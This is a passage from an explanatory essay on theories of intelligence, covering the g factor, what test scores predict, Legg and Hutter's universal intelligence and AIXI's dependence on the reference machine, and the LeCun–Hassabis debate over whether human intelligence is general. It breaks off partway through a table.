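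The *Cattell–Horn–Carroll model* combines the two lines of work, and many modern IQ tests are built around it. Its broad abilities include fluid and crystallised intelligence, short-term memory, processing speed, and the processing of sounds and of visual and spatial information. In this model, a vocabulary question tests the narrow ability of knowing words, which belongs to crystallised intelligence. Crystallised intelligence correlates with the other broad abilities and so contributes to g.

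Although the model carries both their names, Horn and Carroll disagreed about the top of the hierarchy. Horn rejected the general factor altogether, while Carroll thought his factors were more than products of the mathematics and probably reflected physiological differences, such as how fast nerves fire. They could disagree about the same correlations because the model groups abilities by how they vary together and doesn't explain why they do.

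### Why do test scores correlate?

The most common explanation is that g is a real capacity that everyone has to some degree and uses in every mental task. On this view, people with more of it do better on every task, so their scores rise together. Psychologists have disagreed about what this capacity is, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* lists mental energy and mental speed among the proposals. Spearman was more careful in 1904 than many of his successors. He attributed the correlations to a common "Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature for later research.

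After a century of that research, researchers still do not agree on where g comes from, and *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* presents this as the main criticism of the idea. The theory accounts well for differences between people but offers no clues about how the mind is structured or develops.

Another explanation is that different tests use some of the same mental processes. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson criticised Spearman on these grounds as early as 1916. If two tests each depend equally on four independent processes and share two of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5. If every pair of tests in a large set overlaps to some extent, all the correlations will be positive and a general factor will appear, even if no single process is used in every test and none deserves to be called general intelligence.

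*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* sets out several objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to this idea. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, though one would expect them to use few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are obviously related tasks, yet the scores often correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one specific ability and leaves the rest intact.

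In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more developed version, called *process overlap theory*. In their account, the processes that control attention matter most, because many different kinds of tests require them. Other processes are specific to a domain, such as language or space. Unlike in the simple example, strength in one process can't always make up for weakness in another. Somebody with a huge vocabulary will still fail a verbal puzzle if they can't keep the question in mind. This may help with the objection about narrow tests, since a narrow test can put heavy demands on attention. On this view, g is a mathematical consequence of several processes, as *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* explains, and it would be a mistake to look for a single thing behind it.

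In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities start out independent and help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more new words.

A simplified example with two abilities shows how this produces a correlation. Suppose that each person has separate limits for vocabulary and reasoning, and that the two limits are unrelated and vary equally across the population. Each ability ends up at its own limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other ability. Someone whose vocabulary limit is 10 points above average, and whose reasoning limit is average, will end up about 11 points above average in vocabulary and 3.3 points above average in reasoning. The two abilities will correlate at about 0.55. A psychologist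 who tested only adults would find this positive correlation and might well look for a common cause, although there is none in this example.

Scores from a single occasion can't easily distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them predict positive correlations. Tests of the same people at different ages are more useful. If one underlying capacity drives growth in everything, then once that capacity is taken into account, someone's vocabulary today shouldn't help predict how much their reasoning will improve. Mutualism predicts that it will, and that reasoning will also help predict growth in vocabulary. The related *investment theory* holds that people use reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should affect vocabulary but not the other way round.

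*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tests these predictions. The study included 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with higher vocabulary scores at the start improved more in reasoning about visual patterns, and those with higher reasoning scores at the start improved more in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted the changes better than models based on g or investment theory.

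This is fairly good evidence that abilities influence each other, at least in adolescence and early adulthood, but much weaker evidence that such influence explains the whole positive manifold. The study measured only two abilities, on two occasions, when the participants had already done most of their growing up. It did not manipulate vocabulary, so a better school or a more bookish home might have improved both abilities at different times. The comparison also left out process overlap theory, which is mainly about what happens while somebody takes a test.

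Training experiments could test these explanations further. If teaching people vocabulary later improved their reasoning, that would strongly support mutualism. Process overlap theory implies that training should improve performance on tests that use the trained process and on few others. If there is a single capacity, narrow training should leave most other abilities unchanged unless it raises the capacity itself. In practice, these predictions are hard to distinguish because each theory allows for some transfer. The explanations may also all be partly right, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* allows. Children could differ in some general biological respect, their abilities could strengthen one another as they grow, and the tests they take could all require attention.

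### What test scores predict

Test scores would be of little interest outside psychology if they predicted only other test scores. Spearman was already responding to the complaint that high marks in Greek syntax did not show whether a man could command troops or govern a province. He proposed measuring how well each examination reflected general intelligence, and then finding out how much general intelligence mattered for a given post compared with honesty, zeal and physical constitution.

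For a long time, psychologists who study hiring thought that general mental ability mattered a great deal. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of earlier studies, in which general mental ability correlated with job performance at 0.51. This made it one of the best predictors available, and many of their colleagues treated ability tests as the obvious main part of a hiring process.

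The figure of 0.51 had been corrected, and the correction was too large. If a firm hires only applicants with high test scores, scores will have little connection with performance among its employees, because the low scorers were never hired. Statisticians call this *range restriction*, and they adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. The adjustment makes sense when the firm used the test to choose its staff. But about 80% of the studies had tested people who already worked for the firm, and firms had nearly always hired those people by other means. Their scores probably varied almost as much as those of applicants, so a large adjustment made the correlation too high.

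Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded from this that most hiring methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. They cut the estimate for mental ability from 0.51 to 0.31. Their *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) described the practical consequences. Structured interviews, in which the questions are planned in advance, now ranked first at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40.

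Schmidt and Hunter's estimate for mental ability also relied entirely on studies that were at least 50 years old by 2022. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives a corrected correlation of only 0.22 for studies from this century. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in job performance that mental ability accounts for, so the estimated share has fallen from 26% to about 5%.

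Part of this fall may reflect changes in work. Manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, and Sackett and colleagues mention the suggestion that employers now judge people more on teamwork and helping colleagues, which depend less on mental ability. Oh, Le and Roth dispute part of the revision, arguing that range restriction can be serious even when a study tests existing employees. Sackett and colleagues reply that this would require the firm to have hired no more than about one applicant in ten, using a method that correlated with the test at more than 0.70. They find it implausible that the typical study met these conditions.

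The correlation also varies a lot between settings. Even with the average estimated at 0.31, Sackett and colleagues expect a correlation below 0.13 in about one setting out of ten. They also found that leaving mental ability out of a combination of six hiring methods lowered the combination's correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones.

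Mental tests seem to be much better at predicting how well people learn in higher education or long training courses. Psychologists had found strong correlations there for decades. But Sackett and colleagues point out that nobody had yet rechecked those figures for the same statistical problem, so the true correlations could be lower.

These findings make it harder to treat a test score as a measure of how well someone reaches their goals in general, though the positive manifold is still real because the correlations between tests don't depend on job performance. A correlation of 0.22 with job performance is useful to a large employer choosing among thousands of applicants, but many people with high scores are still mediocre at their jobs, and many with low scores are good at them.

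### Is g a mental faculty?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, complains that AI researchers have a vague and outdated idea of human intelligence. He says psychologists use the word "intelligence" in at least two ways. It can mean the mental abilities that all humans share, as in cognitive and evolutionary psychology, or differences between individuals, as in IQ research. "General intelligence", in the sense of the g factor, has the second meaning. Miller therefore calls it a serious misunderstanding to think that humans have general intelligence as a distinct mental faculty, which is why he finds talk of "artificial general intelligence" confusing.

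The mathematics of factor analysis supports his main point. Adding a constant to everyone's scores leaves g unchanged, so g can't be what makes humans as a species good at solving problems. But AI researchers aren't the only people who infer a mental ability from this factor. According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, the most common interpretation of g in psychology also treats it as an ability within each person that determines how well they perform. A single ability might cause the correlations between test scores, but showing this requires evidence beyond the correlations themselves, and the success of the mutualism model in at least one study is a reason to doubt it.

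An obvious reply to Miller is that AI researchers mean something else by "intelligence". Russell's definition in *Human Compatible* doesn't mention IQ, and even *E. coli* meets it to some extent. When someone raised this with Miller, he agreed that Russell's definition was much closer to the idea of shared abilities than to the g factor. It still differs somewhat from that idea because it covers achieving goals by any means, including means that no human has.

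*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes *generality*, how well a system performs across a range of tasks, from *realism*, the assumption that some hidden property called intelligence produces the performance. One can measure generality without believing in the hidden property. In the paper's example, an engineer designing robots to play handball, badminton and polo can try to improve a robot's average performance in all three sports without supposing that it has any "athletic intelligence".

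Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measures generality in this sense, because it adds up rewards and ignores how the agent earned them. Miller's complaint applies to people who give a machine a test designed for humans and treat the score as a measure of some inner trait, not to universal intelligence. Dhar and colleagues also criticise this habit.

Miller still thinks that people confuse the two concepts, for example when they imagine a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900. Modern IQ scales set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. A score of 900 would therefore be more than 53 standard deviations above average. No human population contains anyone close to that score, so there is nobody to rank such a person against, and it is unclear what they could do.

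His other example is confusing the g factor with an ability that could help an agent achieve anything it wants in any domain. The positive manifold gives some reason to expect that a person who is good at mathematics will be better than average at languages. But that person will usually be much worse at languages than at mathematics, and the correlation was observed only in people taking the tests that psychologists chose to give them.

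## Can any agent perform best in every environment?

No agent can perform best in every environment, and two simple environments are enough to prove it. In the first, the agent chooses between a left door that leads to full reward forever and a right door that leads to no reward. In the second, the doors are swapped. The agent has the same information in both when it chooses, so either door gives it full reward in one environment and none in the other. If it tosses a coin, it gets half of the available reward on average in each.

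This doesn't settle whether goal-based definitions of intelligence assume universal, optimal performance, because that phrase could stand for any of four claims:

- The scale of intelligence has a top, meaning a highest possible score.
- Some agent gets that score.
- A real, finite agent can come close to optimal performance in every environment at once.
- The order of the agents below the top isn't arbitrary.

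A definition meant for comparing agents needs an order that isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't need the other three claims. People can compare lengths without believing in a longest possible object. However, Legg and Hutter's critics have weakened the case for their order more than the case for the other claims.

### The top of the scale

Universal intelligence has a highest possible score, which is lower than 1. One computable environment gives full reward whatever the agent does, and another never gives any, so no agent can get full reward in every environment, or none in every environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some policy reaches the maximum if there are finitely many possible actions and observations. The paper's version of the measure discounts future rewards, whereas Legg and Hutter's caps the total reward.

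AIXI has the highest score. Leike remarks in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this isn't surprising, because the measure uses the same weighted mixture of environments that defines AIXI.

But no program can compute AIXI, so no program gets exactly the highest score. This holds for any reference machine used to measure complexity. An agent with the top score therefore exists only if we count agents that nobody could build.

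Programs can nevertheless get as close to the top score as one likes. If the discount factor is 0.95 per round, everything after round 100 makes up only about 0.6% of the total weight on rewards. A program could look up AIXI's first 100 actions in a table, repeat a single action forever after, and still score within 0.006 of AIXI. The table would need about 10^30 entries even if the agent could perceive only two different things in each round. No single program could work out the right table for every number of rounds, because such a program would amount to AIXI.

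A near-maximum score also doesn't imply good performance in every environment. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that for any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score. An agent could fail completely in the infinitely many others and lose very little of its score.

### No free lunch

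By the no free lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. A small case shows why. There are eight functions that answer yes (Y) or no (N) at each of three points, from YYY to NNN. A learner sees the answers at the first two points and has to guess the third. Suppose it always repeats the second answer.

| First two answers | Guess | Right if the function is | Wrong if the function is |
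|---|---|---|---|
| Y, Y | Y | YYY | YYN |
| Y, N | N | YNN | YNY |
| N, Y | Y | NYY | NYN |
| N, N | N | NNN | NNY |

This rule is right for four of the eight functions, and so is every other rule. The two functions in each row match on the first two points, so the learner has to make the same guess for both, and that guess is right for exactly one of them. A different guess would only swap the last two columns of the row. Even a learner that always guesses against the pattern it has seen is right for four functions.

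*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who predicts every morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each day from the days before it. Every rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in another three, and no days right in the last.

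Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that all learning algorithms are equally good. They argue that counting every history equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all eight functions are equally likely, then after two yeses a third yes is exactly as likely as a no, so the learner can't use its data to predict what comes next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do accept the more modest conclusion that any procedure that goes from data alone to predictions must have an *inductive bias*, meaning that it favours some possibilities over others before it sees any data.

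The theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's weighting because it gives simpler environments more weight. Suppose the constant functions YYY and NNN, being simpler, have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six functions have a weight of 1/12 each. Predicting that the third answer will match the second is now right with probability 2/3, and predicting the opposite is right with probability 1/3.

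The choice of weights is harder to justify. With infinitely many environments, any weighting must favor some over others, but this doesn't determine which ones to favor. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, but Hibbard doubts that it applies. The razor is advice about choosing between answers, whereas the environments in a measure of intelligence are the questions. Environments with longer programs pose more difficult questions, so one could argue that they deserve more weight.

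Hibbard also proved a no free lunch result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. His environments have a limited number of states and never return to a state they have left, and he gave equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. For any environment that gives a certain reward for an action in a certain state, there is another that is identical except for that reward. The agent can't tell the two apart until it has acted, and then it can't return to that state to use what it learned. Hibbard thinks our universe also never repeats a state, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere. He concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

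The most persuasive defence of a simplicity bias is that it works well in the actual world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this kind of case for machine learning, arguing that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks have biases that suit it. I see no strong reason to doubt this, but it is an observation about our world, so it can't support a definition that is supposed to come before any observation.

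A predictor can also recover from badly chosen weights because evidence gradually shifts them, but the weights in an intelligence measure stay fixed.

### The diagonal argument

Favouring simple environments raises an agent's average performance, but it can't make a program perform well in every environment. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this for prediction in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam showed that no computable method of prediction can eventually detect every computable pattern.

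*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence in which each symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half at that step, and 1 otherwise. This sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half.

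For example, one sensible predictor estimates the probability of a 1 by adding one to the number of 1s so far and dividing by two more than the number of symbols so far. Its first estimate is 1/2, so the sequence starts with 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so the next symbol is 0. The estimate then returns to 1/2, so the next symbol is 1, and rises to 3/5, so the next is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the predictor never learns this simple pattern. A better predictor would learn it, but the same procedure produces another sequence that the better predictor fails to predict.

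The same argument applies to agents. An environment can reward correct guesses and contain a copy of the agent's program, which it uses to make every guess wrong. An agent that doesn't randomise never earns anything there, while another program that prints the right sequence earns the full reward. So no real, finite agent can come close to optimal performance in every computable environment. This is only a small problem for the definition, since an agent can fail in some environments and still have a high score. The environment's program need only be slightly longer than the agent's, so if the agent is long and sophisticated, the environment in which it fails may have very little weight.

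Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem because they test whatever theories people propose. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that this method finds the true pattern only if someone proposes it. Any specific procedure for proposing theories has the same problem as any specific predictor.

Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI extends to action, gave up computability instead. His method mixes all computable predictors, gives each a weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. The mixture eventually learns any computable pattern, and it never does much worse than any predictor in it. Suppose the penalty is one bit for giving a probability of 1/2 to what happens, two bits for 1/4, and so on. If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/32, the mixture's total penalty exceeds that predictor's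 by at most five bits, however long the sequence. But by Putnam's argument the mixture can't be computable.

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, worked with a wider class of probabilities, but Sterkenburg shows that a version of Putnam's diagonal argument still applies. A program can approximate the probabilities in this class from below, getting ever closer, but it can't calculate how close it is. The class contains a mixture of all its members, which seems to avoid Putnam's argument. However, a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and approximations to a ratio can go down as well as up, so the predictions fall outside the class and the argument applies again. In practice, someone who uses the method also has to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and it fails on some computable sequence.

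AIXI has a similar problem when it is part of the world, because it can consider only environments of Levin's kind and is not of that kind itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if a world contains two AIXIs, each is part of the other's environment, so neither considers the true environment possible. AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, is therefore the best only in worlds that contain no other agent like it.

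AIXI is also modeled as separate from its environment, which can affect what it perceives but cannot overwrite its policy. That assumption is false of any physical computer. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and perceptions together as one sequence. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this direct approach fails, and the paper reports both positive and negative results. It is still unclear what the top of the scale would be for agents that are part of their environment.

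### How much depends on the reference machine?

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent has this property, even one that does nothing. Any agent that behaves differently from the idle agent must act at some point. Some computable environment leads both agents to that point, then gives full reward forever for doing nothing and no reward for anything else. The other agent does worse there, so the idle agent is Pareto optimal even if the other does better everywhere else.

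No agent outperforms another overall when they are compared environment by environment. The ranking comes entirely from the weights, which depend on the reference machine because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another.

In the earlier example, the specialist scored 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1 in environments with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and the generalist scored 0.6 in each. If another reference machine gives the same environments complexities of 5, 3 and 2 bits, both agents behave as before, but the specialist's total becomes 0.031 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.081.

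| | Complexities 2, 3, 5 | Complexities 5, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist** | 0.278 | 0.081 |
| **Generalist** | 0.244 | 0.244 |

Legg and Hutter describe K as nearly independent of the reference machine. Any universal machine can run a program that simulates another, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. This limit is the same for every environment, and Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. In the example, no complexity changes by more than 3 bits, yet one weight is multiplied by eight and another is divided by eight. A 20-bit difference would change a weight by a factor of about a million.

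Hibbard shows how extreme the effect can be. For any environment he chooses, he can design a universal machine on which the one-symbol program "1" produces that environment, which gives it a weight of 1/2. Every other program on this machine must start with a run of extra zeros. If there are ten or more, all other environments together weigh less than 0.001. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue gets nearly the highest possible score, and the basic learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above it scores far lower.

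Leike and Hutter went further and changed the machine that AIXI itself uses. They start from any computable policy and construct an environment that behaves like the usual mixture as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from it, all rewards stop forever. They design a machine that gives this environment, say, 100 times as much weight as the usual mixture. AIXI now expects less than 1% of the maximum reward from any departure, so it will follow the policy whenever it expects more than 1% from doing so. It never discovers that departing would not really stop the rewards, because while it follows the policy, it perceives exactly what it would in the usual mixture.

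"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI follow a particular policy by making it expect that any deviation will probably end all future reward. With such a prior, AIXI may predict only every third symbol of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Its intelligence score, measured on an ordinary reference machine, can then be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Some other reference machine gives the policy of doing nothing a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

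Solomonoff's predictor is less vulnerable to a poor choice of initial weights because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, and this evidence can correct the weights. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If AIXI's initial weights lead it to expect punishment for an action, it has no reason to take that action and test the expectation.

Another of their machines gives every agent the same score if agents care only about a fixed number of rounds. Each environment comes in many equally weighted versions, and each version relabels the agent's actions differently in each round. Averaged over these versions, every choice of actions has the same effect. Hibbard had suggested in 2008 that finding such a machine would be interesting. The result matters because Legg and Hutter had conceded that a no free lunch result under their own weighting would suggest that their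 definition was too broad. This comes close to such a result, although it relies on a very contrived machine that would have to be redesigned if the number of rounds increased.

Researchers have also undermined other claims that AIXI is optimal. Leike and Hutter point out that the convergence theorem Legg and Hutter cited doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no agent converges to the optimum in all of them. In the example of the two doors, an agent that picks the wrong one can never go back. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI can fail even by a weaker standard.

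An agent called BayesExp meets a weaker standard. It explores more than AIXI, and its average shortfall from the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. This is an odd definition of success, because an agent that walks into an inescapable pit counts as optimal from then on, since it can do nothing better there. BayesExp also has to explore even when it expects exploring to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard for intelligence and leave open what would be.

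### Can the ranking be rescued?

The obvious reply is that these reference machines are absurd and that a natural machine would give sensible rankings. There is some support for this, since Legg and Veness's results hardly changed when they varied the number of tape symbols in their reference machine. But those were small changes to one machine, so they are weak evidence about machines with very different designs.

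Nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by considering how easily universal machines can imitate each other. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with moves more likely when the imitating program is short. He looked for a stable set of probabilities that would show which machines are most natural, but no such set exists.

One could instead accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. This excludes some of the worst cases, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. The rule also may not exclude dogmatic priors. If AIXI is to ignore any alternative worth less than about 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The standard machine needs more bits to imitate the dogmatic one, but not many more if the imposed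 policy is as simple as doing nothing.

Another reply is that universal intelligence is a definition, not a test. Legg and Hutter compare it to the definition of a random sequence, roughly one that no program can compress significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many and accept that they might miss one. Defining randomness as passing a particular set of tests would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all.

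This is a good answer to the complaint that Υ is incomputable, but a much weaker one to the problem of the reference machine. Changing the machine alters the complexity of a sequence by a limited number of bits, so whether an infinite sequence is random has the same answer on every machine, even though that answer is hard to find. An agent's universal intelligence, however, is different for each machine, and changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents.

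Leike and Hutter still allow that AIXI may serve as a "gold standard" for AI. Solomonoff had used the same phrase about his theory of prediction, and Sterkenburg questions whether such an ideal offers any guidance. With a suitable choice of machine and computing limits, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal. The ideal's distinctive merit is that it learns every computable pattern, which no computable approximation can do. The only guidance left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg doesn't think that advice required so much mathematics.

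*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes a related objection, that two defences of the theory are incompatible. The first is that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, because predictors based on different machines come to agree. The second is that incomputability doesn't matter, because people can use computable approximations. These approximations don't have the same long-run behaviour, so the first defence doesn't apply to them.

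Hibbard proposes to restrict the environments instead. He would write them in an ordinary programming language and set a minimum and a maximum program length, so that no short program could dominate the score. Actions and observations would be numbers, as in most descriptions of the physical world, so that an agent could make predictions by noticing similarities between situations. He acknowledges that these choices bias the measure towards our world. In his view, our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in the physical world, and a formal measure is useful if its weights capture the right features of that world.

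Weighting environments based on our world seems to be the most promising way to get a ranking that isn't arbitrary. Agents with prior knowledge of Earth can do better on Earth than AIXI, and Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. With weights based on our world, a ranking could count that kind of knowledge in an agent's favor. But the weights have to come from observation, so a goal-based definition that uses them is no longer entirely fixed in advance.

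## Are humans generally intelligent without being universally intelligent?

Humans can learn medicine, plumbing, chess and advanced mathematics, but nobody could do well in every possible environment. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued publicly that human intelligence is too specialised to count as general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

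They agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that a finite system has to specialise to some degree, so neither thinks humans are good at everything.

### The exchange

LeCun made his case in The Information Bottleneck's podcast *EP20*, published on 15 December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that the term stands for human-level intelligence. He said people are under the illusion that they are general. His main example was chess, where people are too slow and have too little memory to get far in exploring the huge tree of possible moves and replies. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things that are hard for people, such as calculus, are easy for computers, while robots still can't do what any cat can do.

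Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He conceded the practical point of the no free lunch theorem, that a finite system has to specialise around the problems it is learning to solve. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and some Turing machines can run any program. On chess, Hassabis found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

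LeCun and three colleagues gave a fuller reply in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two terms. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say that humans can do neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately *Turing-complete*, meaning able in principle to run any program, but think that even if brains were, finite memory, time and attention would limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

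### Does it matter if the brain is a Turing machine?

Turing-completeness is a poor test of intelligence because very simple systems pass it. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. With a large enough grid and the right starting pattern, it can carry out any computation a computer can, but nobody thinks the grid is intelligent.

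Running a program is also much easier than coming up with one. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program's instructions, and so could in theory play chess exactly as the best chess program does. If the program examines a million positions a second and the person takes an hour over each, the person would need about 114 years of nonstop work to get through one second of the program's calculations. Even then, whoever wrote the program would deserve the credit for working out how to play.

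Hassabis claimed more than this, because he spoke of *learning* anything computable. Taken strictly, his claim conflicts with Putnam's diagonal argument. If a program could describe how a brain makes predictions, that brain would fail to learn some computable patterns, however much time, memory and data it had. His claim is more plausible if it means only that, for anything computable, some instructions would enable a person to do it, but this is equally true of a laptop with enough memory.

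Hassabis started by distinguishing general intelligence, which covers a wide range of tasks, from universal intelligence, which covers all of them. When he then defended human generality by appealing to everything computable, he brought back the universality he had just set aside. He didn't need that argument, and human achievements such as science and the 747 are better evidence that humans are generally intelligent.

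### The counting argument

In an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun had also argued that humans are "ridiculously specialized". He pointed out that about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, each eye sends a million bits at a time. Recognising a pattern means answering yes or no to each possible input, so each pattern corresponds to a yes-or-no function of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and two possible answers to each, which makes 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (The interview transcript gives 2^1,000,000, which is only the number of inputs.) The visual cortex can compute a minute fraction of these functions.

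For example, with ten bits there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1,024 of these functions, a number with 309 digits. Some follow a simple rule, such as "yes if the first bit is 1", but almost all have no pattern. Listing a function's answers takes 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2^1,000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in 16 million can be described by a program that short.

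If a ten-bit function has no pattern, neither a person nor a machine could work out its answer to the last of the 1,024 inputs from its answers to the other 1,023, so failing to do so doesn't show a lack of intelligence. But a person who has the complete list of answers on paper can compute any ten-bit function by looking them up.

With a million bits, the list would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. No physical machine could compute most of those functions either. By this argument, every possible machine is "ridiculously specialized", so it can't show that humans are more specialised than anything else. The argument also has little bearing on universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter's measure gives patternless environments almost no weight.

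LeCun's interviewer objected that people can learn in many domains. LeCun replied that their intelligence seems general to them only because they can't imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. He compared those tasks to heat. We can measure the pressure and temperature of a gas, but we know almost nothing about its individual molecules, and he thinks their movements may well contain strong structure that humans aren't wired to perceive. He may be right about gases, but the counting argument would still fail, because almost all ten-bit functions lack a short description regardless of what anyone can perceive.

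In another, much better thought experiment, LeCun imagines that someone cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. He is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex mainly connect to their neighbours, and signals from adjacent points in a scene would now arrive far apart. The scrambled signal would still contain all the original information, and a program could probably work out the original order from which fibres tend to be active together, since adjacent points in a scene usually look alike. If LeCun is right about the child, the human brain would miss a pattern that other systems could learn. That would be real evidence of specialisation, but he has no experiment to support his prediction.

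### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues discuss two reasons people give for calling humans general. One is that an average educated person can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that humans can specialise in any given task, such as medicine or plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it.

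They also use chess as an example. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player of all time, so he shows how far a human can adapt to the game. But it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it.

This may be true, but it concerns how well humans perform, not how many different things they can do. An agent that is mediocre at a thousand unrelated tasks is more general than a chess program, even if it loses every game of chess. To show that humans aren't general, one would need tasks that they can barely learn. Chess isn't one of them, since millions of people have learned it. Echolocation, which the paper mentions in passing, is a better example.

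The tools a player may use also matter. People wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, and anyone who has such a program can use it to beat him too. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals by any available means, how good humans are at chess depends on whether their environment contains a computer.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans adapt and specialise incredibly well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But humans can also design a 747, which they didn't evolve to do. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that engineers are reusing abilities, such as spatial reasoning, that evolved for other purposes. In that case, those abilities cover a very wide range of tasks.

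The charge of circularity is sometimes fair. If someone defines "general intelligence" as the abilities of an educated adult, they discover nothing by finding that educated adults have it. But a researcher could list a range of tasks, including some that only bats or computers do well, and count how many of the tasks humans can learn. The result would depend on the list, but it wouldn't be true by definition.

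### Which disagreements are about facts?

The two sides use "general" in several senses, and humans are general in only some of them.

| What "general" could mean | Are humans general in this sense? |
|---|---|
| Able to learn a wide range of useful tasks | Yes, and both sides agree |
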